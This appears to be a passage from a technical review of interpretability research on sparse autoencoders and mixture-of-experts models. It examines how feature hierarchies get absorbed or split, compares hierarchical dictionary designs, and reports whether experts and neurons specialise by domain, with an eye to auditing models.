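These faults could in principle be accidents of training that better methods would fix. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that several of them follow from the objective itself. The paper sets aside the limits of the encoder and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss, even locally. For two latents *d* and *e* that are sometimes both off, the condition is:

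1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activation of *e* while *d* is off) / (average activation of *e*)

Here θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. Let *d* be "animal" and *e* be "dog". The dog latent never fires while the animal latent is off, so the right-hand side is zero and cos θ must be 1. The two latents would then have the same direction, which would effectively make them one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only while another one is active.

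Tilting the natural dictionary's dog latent slightly towards *p*, by adding a tenth of *p* to *c*, shows why. For dogs, the animal latent can now fire at 0.9 instead of 1, while the dog latent has to fire at about 1.005. The reconstruction is unchanged, and the total activation falls from 2 to about 1.905. Further tilting lowers the total more, until the animal latent no longer fires for dogs. If the dog latent sometimes fired when the animal latent was off, the animal latent would need a negative activation on those inputs to compensate, which ReLU doesn't allow.

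By contrast, "dog" and "car" pass easily. If their directions are perpendicular and the dog latent fires with strength 1 on 5% of inputs, including some without a car, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 20. In general, mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are stable if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of them. If at least half of all inputs belong to none of them, they are stable whatever their directions. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories of this sort. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

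The condition also separates is-a relations from part-whole relations. "Vehicle" and "car" fail the condition because every car is a vehicle. "Car" and "wheel" can meet it, since each can appear without the other. A dictionary might therefore keep separate latents for an object and its parts, even though it can't do so for a kind and a broader kind. This isn't guaranteed, because the condition is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal but not sufficient.

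Making the dictionary wider leads to more splitting, and there is no correct width at which the latents would settle into the network's own categories. Whenever an input needs two latents that point in different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input would incur a smaller sparsity penalty (for example, 1.41 instead of 2). With unlimited latents, the best dictionary has one for each group of inputs that lie in the same direction from the baseline and differ only in strength. "Dog" might split into breeds, then into breeds in particular settings, and eventually into individual inputs.

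Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from one layer of GPT-2 small as it processed English web pages. Among about 14 million pairs of reasonably active latents, none violated the condition on the training text or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations also appeared when the same SAE was applied to other layers, with 22 pairs two layers earlier and 146 four layers earlier.

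Latents behave differently on the unfamiliar text. One latent fires on foreign words such as "résumé" in English text. In French text it fires so often that some grammar latents fire only when it is on, although in English they almost always fire without it. Another latent fires on islands and beaches in English prose but on nested indentation in Python. An auditor who labelled it as a geography latent would be misled about what it does in code.

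The clean result on English text is weaker evidence than it seems from the 14 million passes, because a pair can pass if the specific latent fires without the general one on a single token. The study also tested only one small language model and small samples of the possible larger groups of latents.

### Why splitting does not show that a category is missing

A network may have a general dog feature even if a large dictionary trained on it has latents for thirty breeds and none for "dog". The dictionary's training loss would break up the hierarchy even if the network represented both levels perfectly. In the experiment with four artificial features, the general feature existed by construction, but the SAE's latent for it still failed to activate on some inputs that contained the feature. The "short" experiment supports the same point in a real model, because the "starts with S" direction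 affected the answer even though its latent did not activate.

The missing latent isn't evidence that the network has the general category, either. Finding out would take another method, such as training a probe for "dog" on many breeds, then removing the direction it finds and checking whether the model's answers change. Counting latents is also an unreliable way to count the network's features, because one feature can appear as two latents. In Dorrell's analysis, a single quantity that is active on more than half of inputs is stored most efficiently as two latents pointing in opposite directions.

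### Testing recovery with known features

In the faults described so far, the SAE gets related features wrong but recovers unrelated ones correctly. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers test recovery on synthetic activations built from features they chose.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features at random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight or fewer active at a time, and varied the sparsity penalty, the width of the dictionary and the share of features arranged in parent-child pairs. None of the 200 trained SAEs fully recovered the features, which required each feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None merged a parent and child feature either, although in theory the best dictionary merges them in the simplest case of only two features. The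 SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent, and the share of latents that fired was 10 to 28 times higher than the true share of active features.

Doubling the training time in one of these settings changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the small batches normally used in practice, also produced no full recoveries and no merges, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to represent 256 features separately.

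The test was demanding, because eight active features in 64 dimensions is more crowded than many toy experiments and the standard for full recovery is strict. Every run also used the same random set of directions, and the SAE was a plain one with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, without the improvements in newer designs. The result shows that such an SAE can reconstruct activations very well and still find almost none of the features, but not that this always happens. It is also a reason to be cautious about theories of optimal dictionaries, since training may not reach the optimum. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the limited data or the path of training is responsible for the failure.

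Korznikov and colleagues tested four newer designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, which shares its limit on active latents across a batch of inputs, matched only 3 with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. An audit could therefore miss features for hazardous chemistry, which is probably much rarer in a model's training text than sport or cooking.

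Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features, about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. None of the five designs they tried was perfect. They argue that a design that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is very unlikely to work on a real language model. This is a fair argument against designs that fail badly, as several did in the 3,200-feature test, but it is less persuasive against imperfect ones, because a real network may arrange its features in ways that are easier to recover than random directions.

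Standard scores on real models do not settle the matter. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on how interpretable their latents were (0.87 compared with 0.90) and about the same on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 compared with 0.72). The least restricted version was not fully random, since each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. It could then reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to the start. Even so, the small gap means that a readable label on a latent is weak evidence that the network has a matching feature.

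## Building category hierarchies into the dictionary

Ordinary SAE training produces an unordered list of latents that doesn't show which ones belong together or which are more general. Some researchers sort the latents after training, while others change the training so that it produces a grouped dictionary.

### Sorting latents after training

One clue is which latents fire together. If a "tennis racket" latent hardly ever fires without a "tennis" latent, then "tennis" is probably the more general of the two. Suppose that in 500,000 photographs the racket latent fires on 1,000, the tennis latent fires on 5,000, and both fire on 960. Then

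P(tennis fires, given that racket fires) = 960/1,000 = 0.96

P(racket fires, given that tennis fires) = 960/5,000 ≈ 0.19

If we draw an edge whenever the probability is at least 0.9, "tennis" becomes the parent of "tennis racket", and there is no edge in the other direction.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use this threshold in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, with a method from Wittenmayer and colleagues that weights each photograph by how strongly the child latent fires. The weighting matters if the parent does not fire on the child's clearest examples. If the racket latent fires with an average strength of 2 on the 960 shared photographs and 6 on the other 40, the weighted probability is 1,920/2,160, or about 0.89, which is too low to keep the edge. They also discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 photographs, small isolated fragments of the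 graph, and latents with hundreds of children, which are often noise.

This rule can't distinguish an is-a relation from a part-whole relation. If nearly every photograph of a wheel also shows a car, "car" becomes the parent of "wheel". Grandien and colleagues deliberately accept a loose relation, since a racket is an aspect of tennis, not a kind of tennis. That may suit someone collecting latents for a vehicle module, but the graph won't show whether a child is a kind of its parent or just tends to appear with it.

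Another clue is each latent's decoder direction, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Latents with similar decoder directions may have related meanings, but similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which latent is the parent. Very similar latents may also be copies. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a cosine similarity above 0.9 as a sign of duplication.

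In the earlier animal example, co-activation reveals the link between "animal" and "dog" only when the SAE recovers both features, and similarity of direction reveals it only after absorption. When both features are recovered, their directions are perpendicular, with a similarity of 0, but the animal latent fires for every dog. After absorption, the similarity is 0.71, but the two latents never fire together.

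### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

Sorting can't restore a general latent that training has damaged, so several designs change the training. One of these designs, the Matryoshka SAE, comes in two versions.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest dictionaries of different sizes. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times: from its first 2,048 latents alone, from its first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. If *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the main part of the loss is the sum of the five errors:

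loss = Σₘ ‖*a* − *â*ₘ‖²

This design is meant to prevent absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but not for "dog". On a dog, whose activation is *p* + *c*, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the animal latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. In an ordinary SAE, the dog latent could reconstruct both *p* and *c* when the animal latent doesn't fire, but the smallest dictionary has no dog latent.

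In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that didn't fire on "Lily", because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

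Bussmann and colleagues also ran a test relevant to whether a group of latents can be independent. They switched off the latents most relevant to one class and checked how well separate classifiers could still recognise that class and others. The Matryoshka SAE confined the loss of accuracy to the target class better than the six other designs they compared. This is encouraging, but the test measured the classifiers' accuracy, not the language model's own answers.

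The Matryoshka SAE has moderate drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Chanin and colleagues also found that the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest sparsity levels instead. The dictionary stays the same size, but during training the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from its few strongest latents, then from more, up to the whole dictionary. The training loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. No latent has a fixed place in the hierarchy, but latents that give a good rough reconstruction need to be among the strongest, while those that add finer detail can fire more weakly.

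They wanted to avoid TopK's fixed number of active latents and the way an ordinary sparsity penalty shrinks activations, rather than to address absorption. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, one version explained more than 99% of the variance with 83% of its latents at zero. A TopK SAE limited to 256 active latents did nearly as well with 90% at zero, so one drawback of the new version is a less sparse description.

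### Putting specific latents under general ones

In a Matryoshka SAE the hierarchy is only a tendency that training encourages. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build it into the structure. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has a dictionary of general latents and a small dictionary of specific latents beneath each one. It relies on earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a sum:

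corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

For each activation, the H-SAE picks 32 general latents. Only these latents pass the activation to their own small dictionaries, each of which has 16 or 64 specific latents and adds one of them to the reconstruction. A corgi latent under "dog" therefore can't fire unless the dog latent does, which rules out the usual form of absorption between them.

The loss adds the error of the full reconstruction to a tenth of the error from reconstructing with the general latents alone. Without this second term, the general latents could end up only selecting which of the dictionaries below them are used. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between general latents and keep activations sparse. The extra computation is small. An H-SAE with 16,000 general latents and 16 specific ones under each has over 250,000 specific latents, but evaluates only 512 of them for any one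 activation.

On Wikipedia text processed by Gemma 2-2B, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE and showed less absorption. It also used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents at the end of English sentences and their French translations, an average of 8.4 of the 16 differed for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

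The evidence that the groups form real hierarchies is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. One general latent for marriage has specific latents for engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a specific latent for Stanford. These groups make sense by topic, but the specific concepts are not subtypes of the general ones. The structure is also rigid, since every general latent has the same number of specific latents and can use only one at a time. If a single activation represents a photograph of a corgi and a greyhound, the dog latent can add only one of the breeds.

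Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, allows more freedom by choosing latents one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the encoder of an SAE called MP-SAE. Suppose the activation is 3*p* + 2*c*. The encoder compares it with every direction in the dictionary, picks "animal" as the best fit, and subtracts 3*p*. It then compares the remainder, 2*c*, with the dictionary and picks "dog". Training adjusts the dictionary so that a limited number of these steps reconstructs the activation well.

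The design is meant for features that are perpendicular across the levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. The selection rule doesn't prevent absorption by itself. If the dictionary already had a merged direction, (*p* + *c*)/√2, it would score about 3.5 and be chosen ahead of "animal", which scores 3. But in a synthetic test, training MP-SAE produced the right directions. The test used a tree of 20 features, with 11 parents and nine children, split equally among three of the parents. Ordinary SAEs pulled the children's directions towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but pushed siblings away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both relations, though it also got worse when the siblings were very similar.

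MP-SAE also reconstructed the activations of four image models better than the other designs did with the same number of active latents. But its encoder has to search the dictionary once for every latent it selects, and an early choice that looks best may not lead to the best overall set. Costa and colleagues also warn that the method may be a poor match for categorical structure, which would be a drawback for finding category modules.

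### Dividing the dictionary among experts

The Switch SAE looks even more like a set of modules. It is a mixture of experts in which each expert is a small SAE and a router sends each activation to one expert. Training adjusts the router and the experts together. The aim is to save computation. In tests on GPT-2 small, a Switch SAE could often match the error of an ordinary TopK SAE with about a tenth of the training compute.

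However, the experts do not divide the features cleanly. With the same total number of latents, the Switch SAE reconstructs activations worse than an ordinary SAE, and 5% to 10% of its latents have a near-duplicate. Mudide and colleagues suggest that this happens because features from any two groups will sometimes occur together. An expert for medicine, for example, would need its own copies of features for numbers or negation because the router prevents it from using those in another expert.

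The remaining specialisation is moderate. When the team matched each latent in one expert with the closest latent in another, every pair of experts was more alike than random blocks of the same size from an ordinary SAE. The training loss also pushes the router to send equal shares of activations to all experts, but there is no reason to expect medicine and football to make up equal shares of a model's text.

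Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, likewise found that Switch SAE experts often learn the same features, and that one latent could respond strongly to both "travel" and "boxer". Their version activates several experts for each input and keeps the strongest latents across them. It also amplifies the differences between the latents within each expert. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing designs with experts. Most of the gain from activating several experts came from adding the second, and versions that activated only one were inaccurate and unstable. The lower redundancy doesn't show that any expert corresponds to a subject a person would name.

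### Testing whether the hierarchies mean anything

Most of these teams used their own tests, which makes the designs hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy and, for each, a measure that needs no human labels.

| Requirement | What it demands | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A latent has one clear meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activation |
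| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | The parent fires when the child does | Share of the child's images on which the parent fires |
| Activation dominance | The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | Share of images on which it does, when both fire |
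| Frequent refinement | A parent usually comes with a child | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child fires |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and children get stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when any child fires |

They applied these measures to six types of SAE: an ordinary TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, H-SAE, MP-SAE and EWG-SAE, which puts latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,100 latents. The activations came from CLIP, from DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and from Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. For Gemma-4, which represents each image as 280 patches, they used 50,000 images to build the graphs and 70,000 to evaluate them.

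Even the ordinary TopK SAE's latents could be partly arranged into a hierarchy. On CLIP, about a third of them entered the graph, and the children were mostly related to one another and more specific than their parents. But like most of the graphs, this one was shallow, with only 80 of its 2,120 latents below the second level. Parents also seldom fired together with any of their children.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels did much better. Its graph contained 3,341 latents, 1,147 of them below the second level, and its parents fired with their children more often. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its latents fired on largely the same images as their closest sibling, and latents hardly became more specific below the second level. The version with nested dictionary sizes had more consistent activations than TopK, but it learned mostly abstract features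 with no clear order from general to specific. EWG-SAE did not improve on TopK.

H-SAE guarantees that a parent feature fires whenever one of its children does, but its groups had little meaning. In almost every pair, the child was less specific than the parent by the team's measure, because many children had no coherent meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

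This result may not contradict the good results on text, because the tests differed in more than the type of data. Grandien and colleagues gave the H-SAE only 361 general latents, and about 9% of them (32) fired on each input, compared with 0.2% in a version with 16,000. General latents that fire so often may be too vague to have sensible children. The comparison also put the H-SAE at a disadvantage because its built-in graph includes every latent, whereas building a graph after training discarded 46% to 84% of the latents in the other non-empty CLIP graphs. The result is good evidence that a fixed structure doesn't guarantee meaningful groups, but weaker evidence that H-SAEs can't find them.

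MP-SAE had the most accurate reconstructions of the six, but its graph on CLIP was empty. After its encoder subtracts one direction, little remains for similar latents to reconstruct, so related latents rarely fire together. This doesn't contradict the synthetic test, which checked the dictionary's directions, not which latents fired together. When Grandien and colleagues rebuilt MP-SAE's graph with a different similarity measure, it was no longer empty, but only 3% of its edges led to a more specific child.

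A subtler fault, which the team calls soft absorption, appeared in all five designs that produced a graph on CLIP. The general latent still fires, but it gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. A dog latent that points partly towards "animal" would have this effect, because it supplies part of the animal direction and leaves less for the animal latent to add. In every design, the correlation between parents and children was positive on average but negative in many groups. An auditor who used the strength of a "medicine" latent to judge how medical a text is could therefore get a low reading on the most specialised text.

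Grandien and colleagues suggest that removing both forms of absorption may require less sparsity. They argue that a less sparse dictionary whose general and specific latents fire consistently could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. The success of the SAE trained with nested sparsity levels gives this some support, since it also learns to reconstruct with many active latents. But the team kept only the 64 strongest activations of every SAE for its measurements, so it didn't test the idea directly. Some pressure toward sparsity is still needed, because without it many different sets of directions would reconstruct the activations equally well, and most would have no readable meaning.

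The automatic measures can miss a bad group. In one hierarchy learned from CLIP, a latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These have little in common except the English word, but CLIP places them close together because it learned from captions. Removing the "pool" group to make a model forget swimming would also remove billiards. The measures compute similarity from image embeddings, so this kind of error in the encoder can carry over to them. The team recommends human inspection alongside the measures.

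The team applied the measures of structure to the known ImageNet hierarchy, and the child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. This supports the abstractness measure, but ImageNet has no latents, so it cannot be used to test the measures of activation. The scores also depend on how the graph was built. For example, activation implication is high partly because the 0.9 threshold excluded pairs that would score badly. Changing the threshold or the similarity measure altered the graphs but largely preserved the ranking of the designs. None of the seven measures involves ablation, so a group could meet all the requirements and still fail the tests of sufficiency and independence.

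## What the experts in trained mixture models hold

A sparse dictionary sorts a network's activations into groups, but the network still runs as a whole. Mixture-of-experts language models are already divided into subnetworks, called experts, that have separate weights, and only a few of them run for each token. If one expert handled medicine, an auditor could log when it runs, study its weights and delete it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces experts like that.

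### The router and the weighted sum

A mixture-of-experts layer usually takes the place of an MLP layer. A small router gives each expert in the layer a score for the current token. The layer keeps the *k* highest scores and, in many models, converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. If expert *j* has weight *g*ⱼ and output *u*ⱼ, the layer's output is

*y* = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*u*ⱼ

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2, so only the first two experts run. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into weights, gives the first a weight of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the second about 0.27.

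Developers use this design because it saves computation. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. It matches or beats Llama-2-70B on standard benchmarks, though Llama-2-70B uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token.

The router learns from the same training loss as the rest of the model, usually with an added penalty for using some experts much more than others. In an image model described in *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) add up the weight each expert receives over a batch of inputs and use the penalty

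0.1 × (standard deviation of the totals / mean of the totals)²

If four experts receive totals of 400, 300, 200 and 100, the squared ratio is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.02. If all four receive 250, the penalty is zero. The calculation does not involve subjects. As in the Switch SAE, the penalty may even discourage a division by subject, by spreading a common subject over several experts and making rare subjects share one.

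The experts still have to differ in some way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that experts receiving the same kinds of input would become duplicates and waste parameters. But they argue that nobody should expect the differences to follow human categories unless developers add an explicit objective for that, as some have begun to do.

### The dispute over specialisation

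Reports on the language models DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE found experts that run more often on text from particular domains. Reports on Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing has little to do with domains and depends on surface properties, such as which token the model is reading. If so, an expert might handle opening brackets in both programs and medical articles.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that both sides ran labelled text through the model and counted how often it selected each expert. In a layer that selects 8 of its 128 experts for each token, an evenly used expert runs on 6.25% of tokens. An expert that ran on 15% of GitHub tokens and 5% of other tokens would look like a code expert.

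Such counts can't settle the dispute, because they can only test categories that the analyst chose beforehand. The labels available for large text collections, such as "code" or "maths", are probably much coarser than a division among 128 experts. They also apply to whole documents, whereas the router decides token by token, so every token in a maths problem about a baker counts as maths, even though most of the problem may be a story about bread. An expert can also be among the eight selected while adding almost nothing to the result.

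Artificial data would avoid the labelling problem. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), early work found that experts specialise in well-defined clusters when the data contain them, but it is unclear whether this holds for real language.

Two recent papers reject both original positions. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) automatically labelled hundreds of experts and concluded, according to Zhuo and colleagues' summary, that each does a fine-grained task instead of covering a domain or a type of token. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert covers several unrelated "micro-domains". If so, experts are polysemantic, much like the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

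### Tracing latents back to experts

Zhuo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to avoid choosing categories in advance. The model has 48 such layers, each with 128 experts, and 8 experts per layer run for each token. The team trained a dictionary of about a million latents for each of layers 4, 30 and 46.

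The method works because the layer's output is a sum over experts, and the encoder starts by taking a dot product with that output. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the activation of any latent that fires splits exactly into one contribution per expert plus a constant:

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) + *b*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to read latent *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the latent's offset. Suppose three experts run with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs have dot products of 8, 1 and −2 with *w*ᵢ. They contribute 4, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to 3.9. With an offset of −0.5, the latent's activation is 3.4.

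The team then discarded the negative contributions, so in this example the first expert gets 93% of the credit, the second gets 7% and the third gets none. They did so because the data include only latents that fired. An expert that suppresses a latent completely leaves no record, which would bias any statistics on suppression. The choice is sensible, but it means that an expert that mainly suppressed latents would seem to do very little. Even for latents that did fire, an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight running experts made a negative contribution, depending on the layer.

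An expert counted as dominant for a latent if its share, averaged over 1.5 billion tokens, was at least 20%. An even split among 128 experts would give each 0.8%. Between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

Different experts also dominated mostly different latents. At layer 30, about a quarter of latents had more than one dominant expert. A tenth of the 8,128 possible pairs of experts accounted for 78.5% of this overlap, and 40.5% of pairs shared no latents. If the overlap had been spread evenly, each pair would have shared about 35. The other two layers gave similar results.

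This is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a "dominant" expert may supply only a fifth of a latent's activation. Dictionary size probably matters too. With a million latents for a layer of 2,048 dimensions, many latents will be extremely specific, such as one that fires only on the "<=" in a binary search. Such a latent fires in nearly identical contexts, where the router is likely to pick the same experts each time. A broad "code" latent in a smaller dictionary might draw on dozens of experts.

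To find out what the experts in layer 30 do, the team had the language model GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 latents dominated by each expert. For four experts, GPT-5.5 also judged how many descriptions fitted a theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents on the theme | Share among other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
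| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These themes are real subjects, but they are much narrower than "code" or "maths", so an analyst who counted expert selections across all code could easily miss them.

Other experts combine subjects with no obvious connection, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde would predict. Expert 72 covers coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, expert 111 covers competitive programming in Python and *Star Wars*, and expert 3 covers Christian theology and the mechanics of role-playing games. GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into 11 groups and placed 36 in groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and formatting, or names and identifiers.

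The division is also very uneven. Computing has 28 experts and mathematics and reasoning has 20, but art appears in only one label, which it shares with animals. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the proportions of the training data, though they can't check because Qwen3's developers haven't published those proportions. A penalty for uneven use of experts would also tend to give common subjects more experts.

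An auditor looking for a medicine module would find at least six candidates in layer 30, with labels that mention biomedical terminology, symptoms, research terms, anatomy, treatment, and genetics and disease. The auditor would also have to decide whether to include the expert that combines fitness with algorithms. Expert 50 in layer 30 has no special connection to expert 50 in layer 31, so the auditor would have to repeat the search in the other 47 layers.

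The labels are plausible but have not been tested causally. The team studied only one model and did not remove any experts. They hypothesize that removing an expert would mainly affect the latents it dominates, but leave this for others to test. The dictionary for layer 30 leaves 25% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, more than in the other two layers. GPT-5.5 both wrote the descriptions and judged whether they fitted the themes.

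### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, which may specialise even if the expert as a whole does not. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined these neurons in six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used nine groups of text, which they call domains. One was programming code, and the other eight covered medicine, mathematics, Chinese and general chat, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions.

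When a neuron has activation *a* and its expert has routing weight *p*, the neuron adds *p* × *a* × *w* to the layer's output, where *w* is the neuron's list of output weights. The team scored each neuron's importance to a domain by combining the sizes of these additions over all the domain's tokens:

importance = ‖*w*‖ √(Σ (*pa*)²)

They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, which is 6,144 of 98,304 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two sets chosen at random would overlap by about 6%. Sets chosen using separate documents from the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model, and sets from different domains by 15% to 24%.

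So the models use different neurons for different domains, though some of the agreement within a domain may reflect the style of particular sources, because both samples came from the same few datasets. Format also mattered a lot. In five of the models, the sets of neurons for medical free text and medical exam questions overlapped by only 41% to 52%. A medicine module built from exam questions would probably miss many of the neurons the model uses when a patient asks for advice.

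Each domain's neurons were concentrated in some experts, but those experts also held neurons from other domains. The 10% of experts with the most neurons from a domain's set held 42% to 74% of that set. On average, only 28% to 40% of the neurons in a set belonged to no other domain's set, and the team used these exclusive neurons to determine which domains each expert was enriched for. For example, if code accounts for 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched for code by a factor of three, even though 70% of its exclusive neurons belong to other domains.

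On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and they contained 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. On new text, the enriched experts' combined share of the router's selections was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for the others.

This could explain the findings on both sides of the dispute. An analyst who counts how often the router selects each expert can find that one favours code, because that expert holds more than its share of code neurons and the router sends it more code. But an analyst looking for an expert that handles only code may not find one, because the same experts also hold neurons for medicine and chat.

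Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every text sample. The overlap between domains rose, for example from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so some of the sharing comes from common tokens. But 74% to 91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained, so the models use partly different neurons for the same token in a program and in a medical text.

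The choice of experts can't explain all of the difference between domains either. If it did, the neurons within each expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain, and the sets for different domains could overlap by 29% to 49%. The observed overlap is 15% to 24%, so two domains often use different neurons inside the same expert, and deleting the whole expert would remove both sets.

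To test whether the models need these neurons, the team switched off the top 10% for one domain and tested the model on tasks from that domain. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Qwen3-30B-A3B had previously scored 87% and 88% on those tests. Removing either set of maths neurons reduced scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, to about 1% or less. Removing the same number of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 percentage points, so the larger drops depended on which neurons were removed.

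The effects for medicine were smaller. On PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research, five of the six models lost between 5 and 38 points. The sixth improved from 15% to as much as 46%, but only because it stopped answering "maybe" to almost every question.

The experiment does not measure how well a model does maths after losing its code neurons, which is the comparison an auditor would most want. The removed sets include neurons shared with other domains, and shared neurons made up most of the slightly smaller sets used to measure overlap. A model that scores zero on programming may have lost only its knowledge of code, or it may no longer be able to write coherent text about anything.

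The importance of individual neurons also changes during training, even when the experts look stable. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's main training, the median rank correlation of importance was 0.99 for whole experts and 0.94 for neurons. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average correlation for neurons was 0.34. In the released versions, the largest later change came with supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example answers, and the rankings barely moved after that. An auditor who mapped the neurons before fine-tuning should therefore map them again.

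### Experts in an image model

In image models, too, researchers usually judge experts by which inputs the router sends them. Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared this with what the experts themselves respond to. They trained small convolutional mixtures in which three shared blocks of layers are followed by 4, 8 or 16 experts, and two experts run for each image. Training used no class labels and rewarded the model for giving similar outputs to two altered versions of one photograph and different outputs to different photographs.

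The router seemed to sort images by category. Most experts received mainly living things or mainly objects, and the images with the highest router scores for an expert were often all of one kind, such as trucks or birds. The researchers then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and measured the strength of each expert's output. On a more varied collection of photographs, an expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer pictures happened to share.

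They also compared the experts with 66 properties that people use when judging how similar objects are, such as "metallic" or "animal-related". For one expert in the four-expert model, "animal-related" best predicted the router's scores, but "fine-grained pattern" best predicted the strength of the expert's output. An auditor who named this expert from its routing would call it an animal expert, which would be partly wrong. A name based on output strength would also be incomplete, because all 66 properties together explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in output strength across the four experts.

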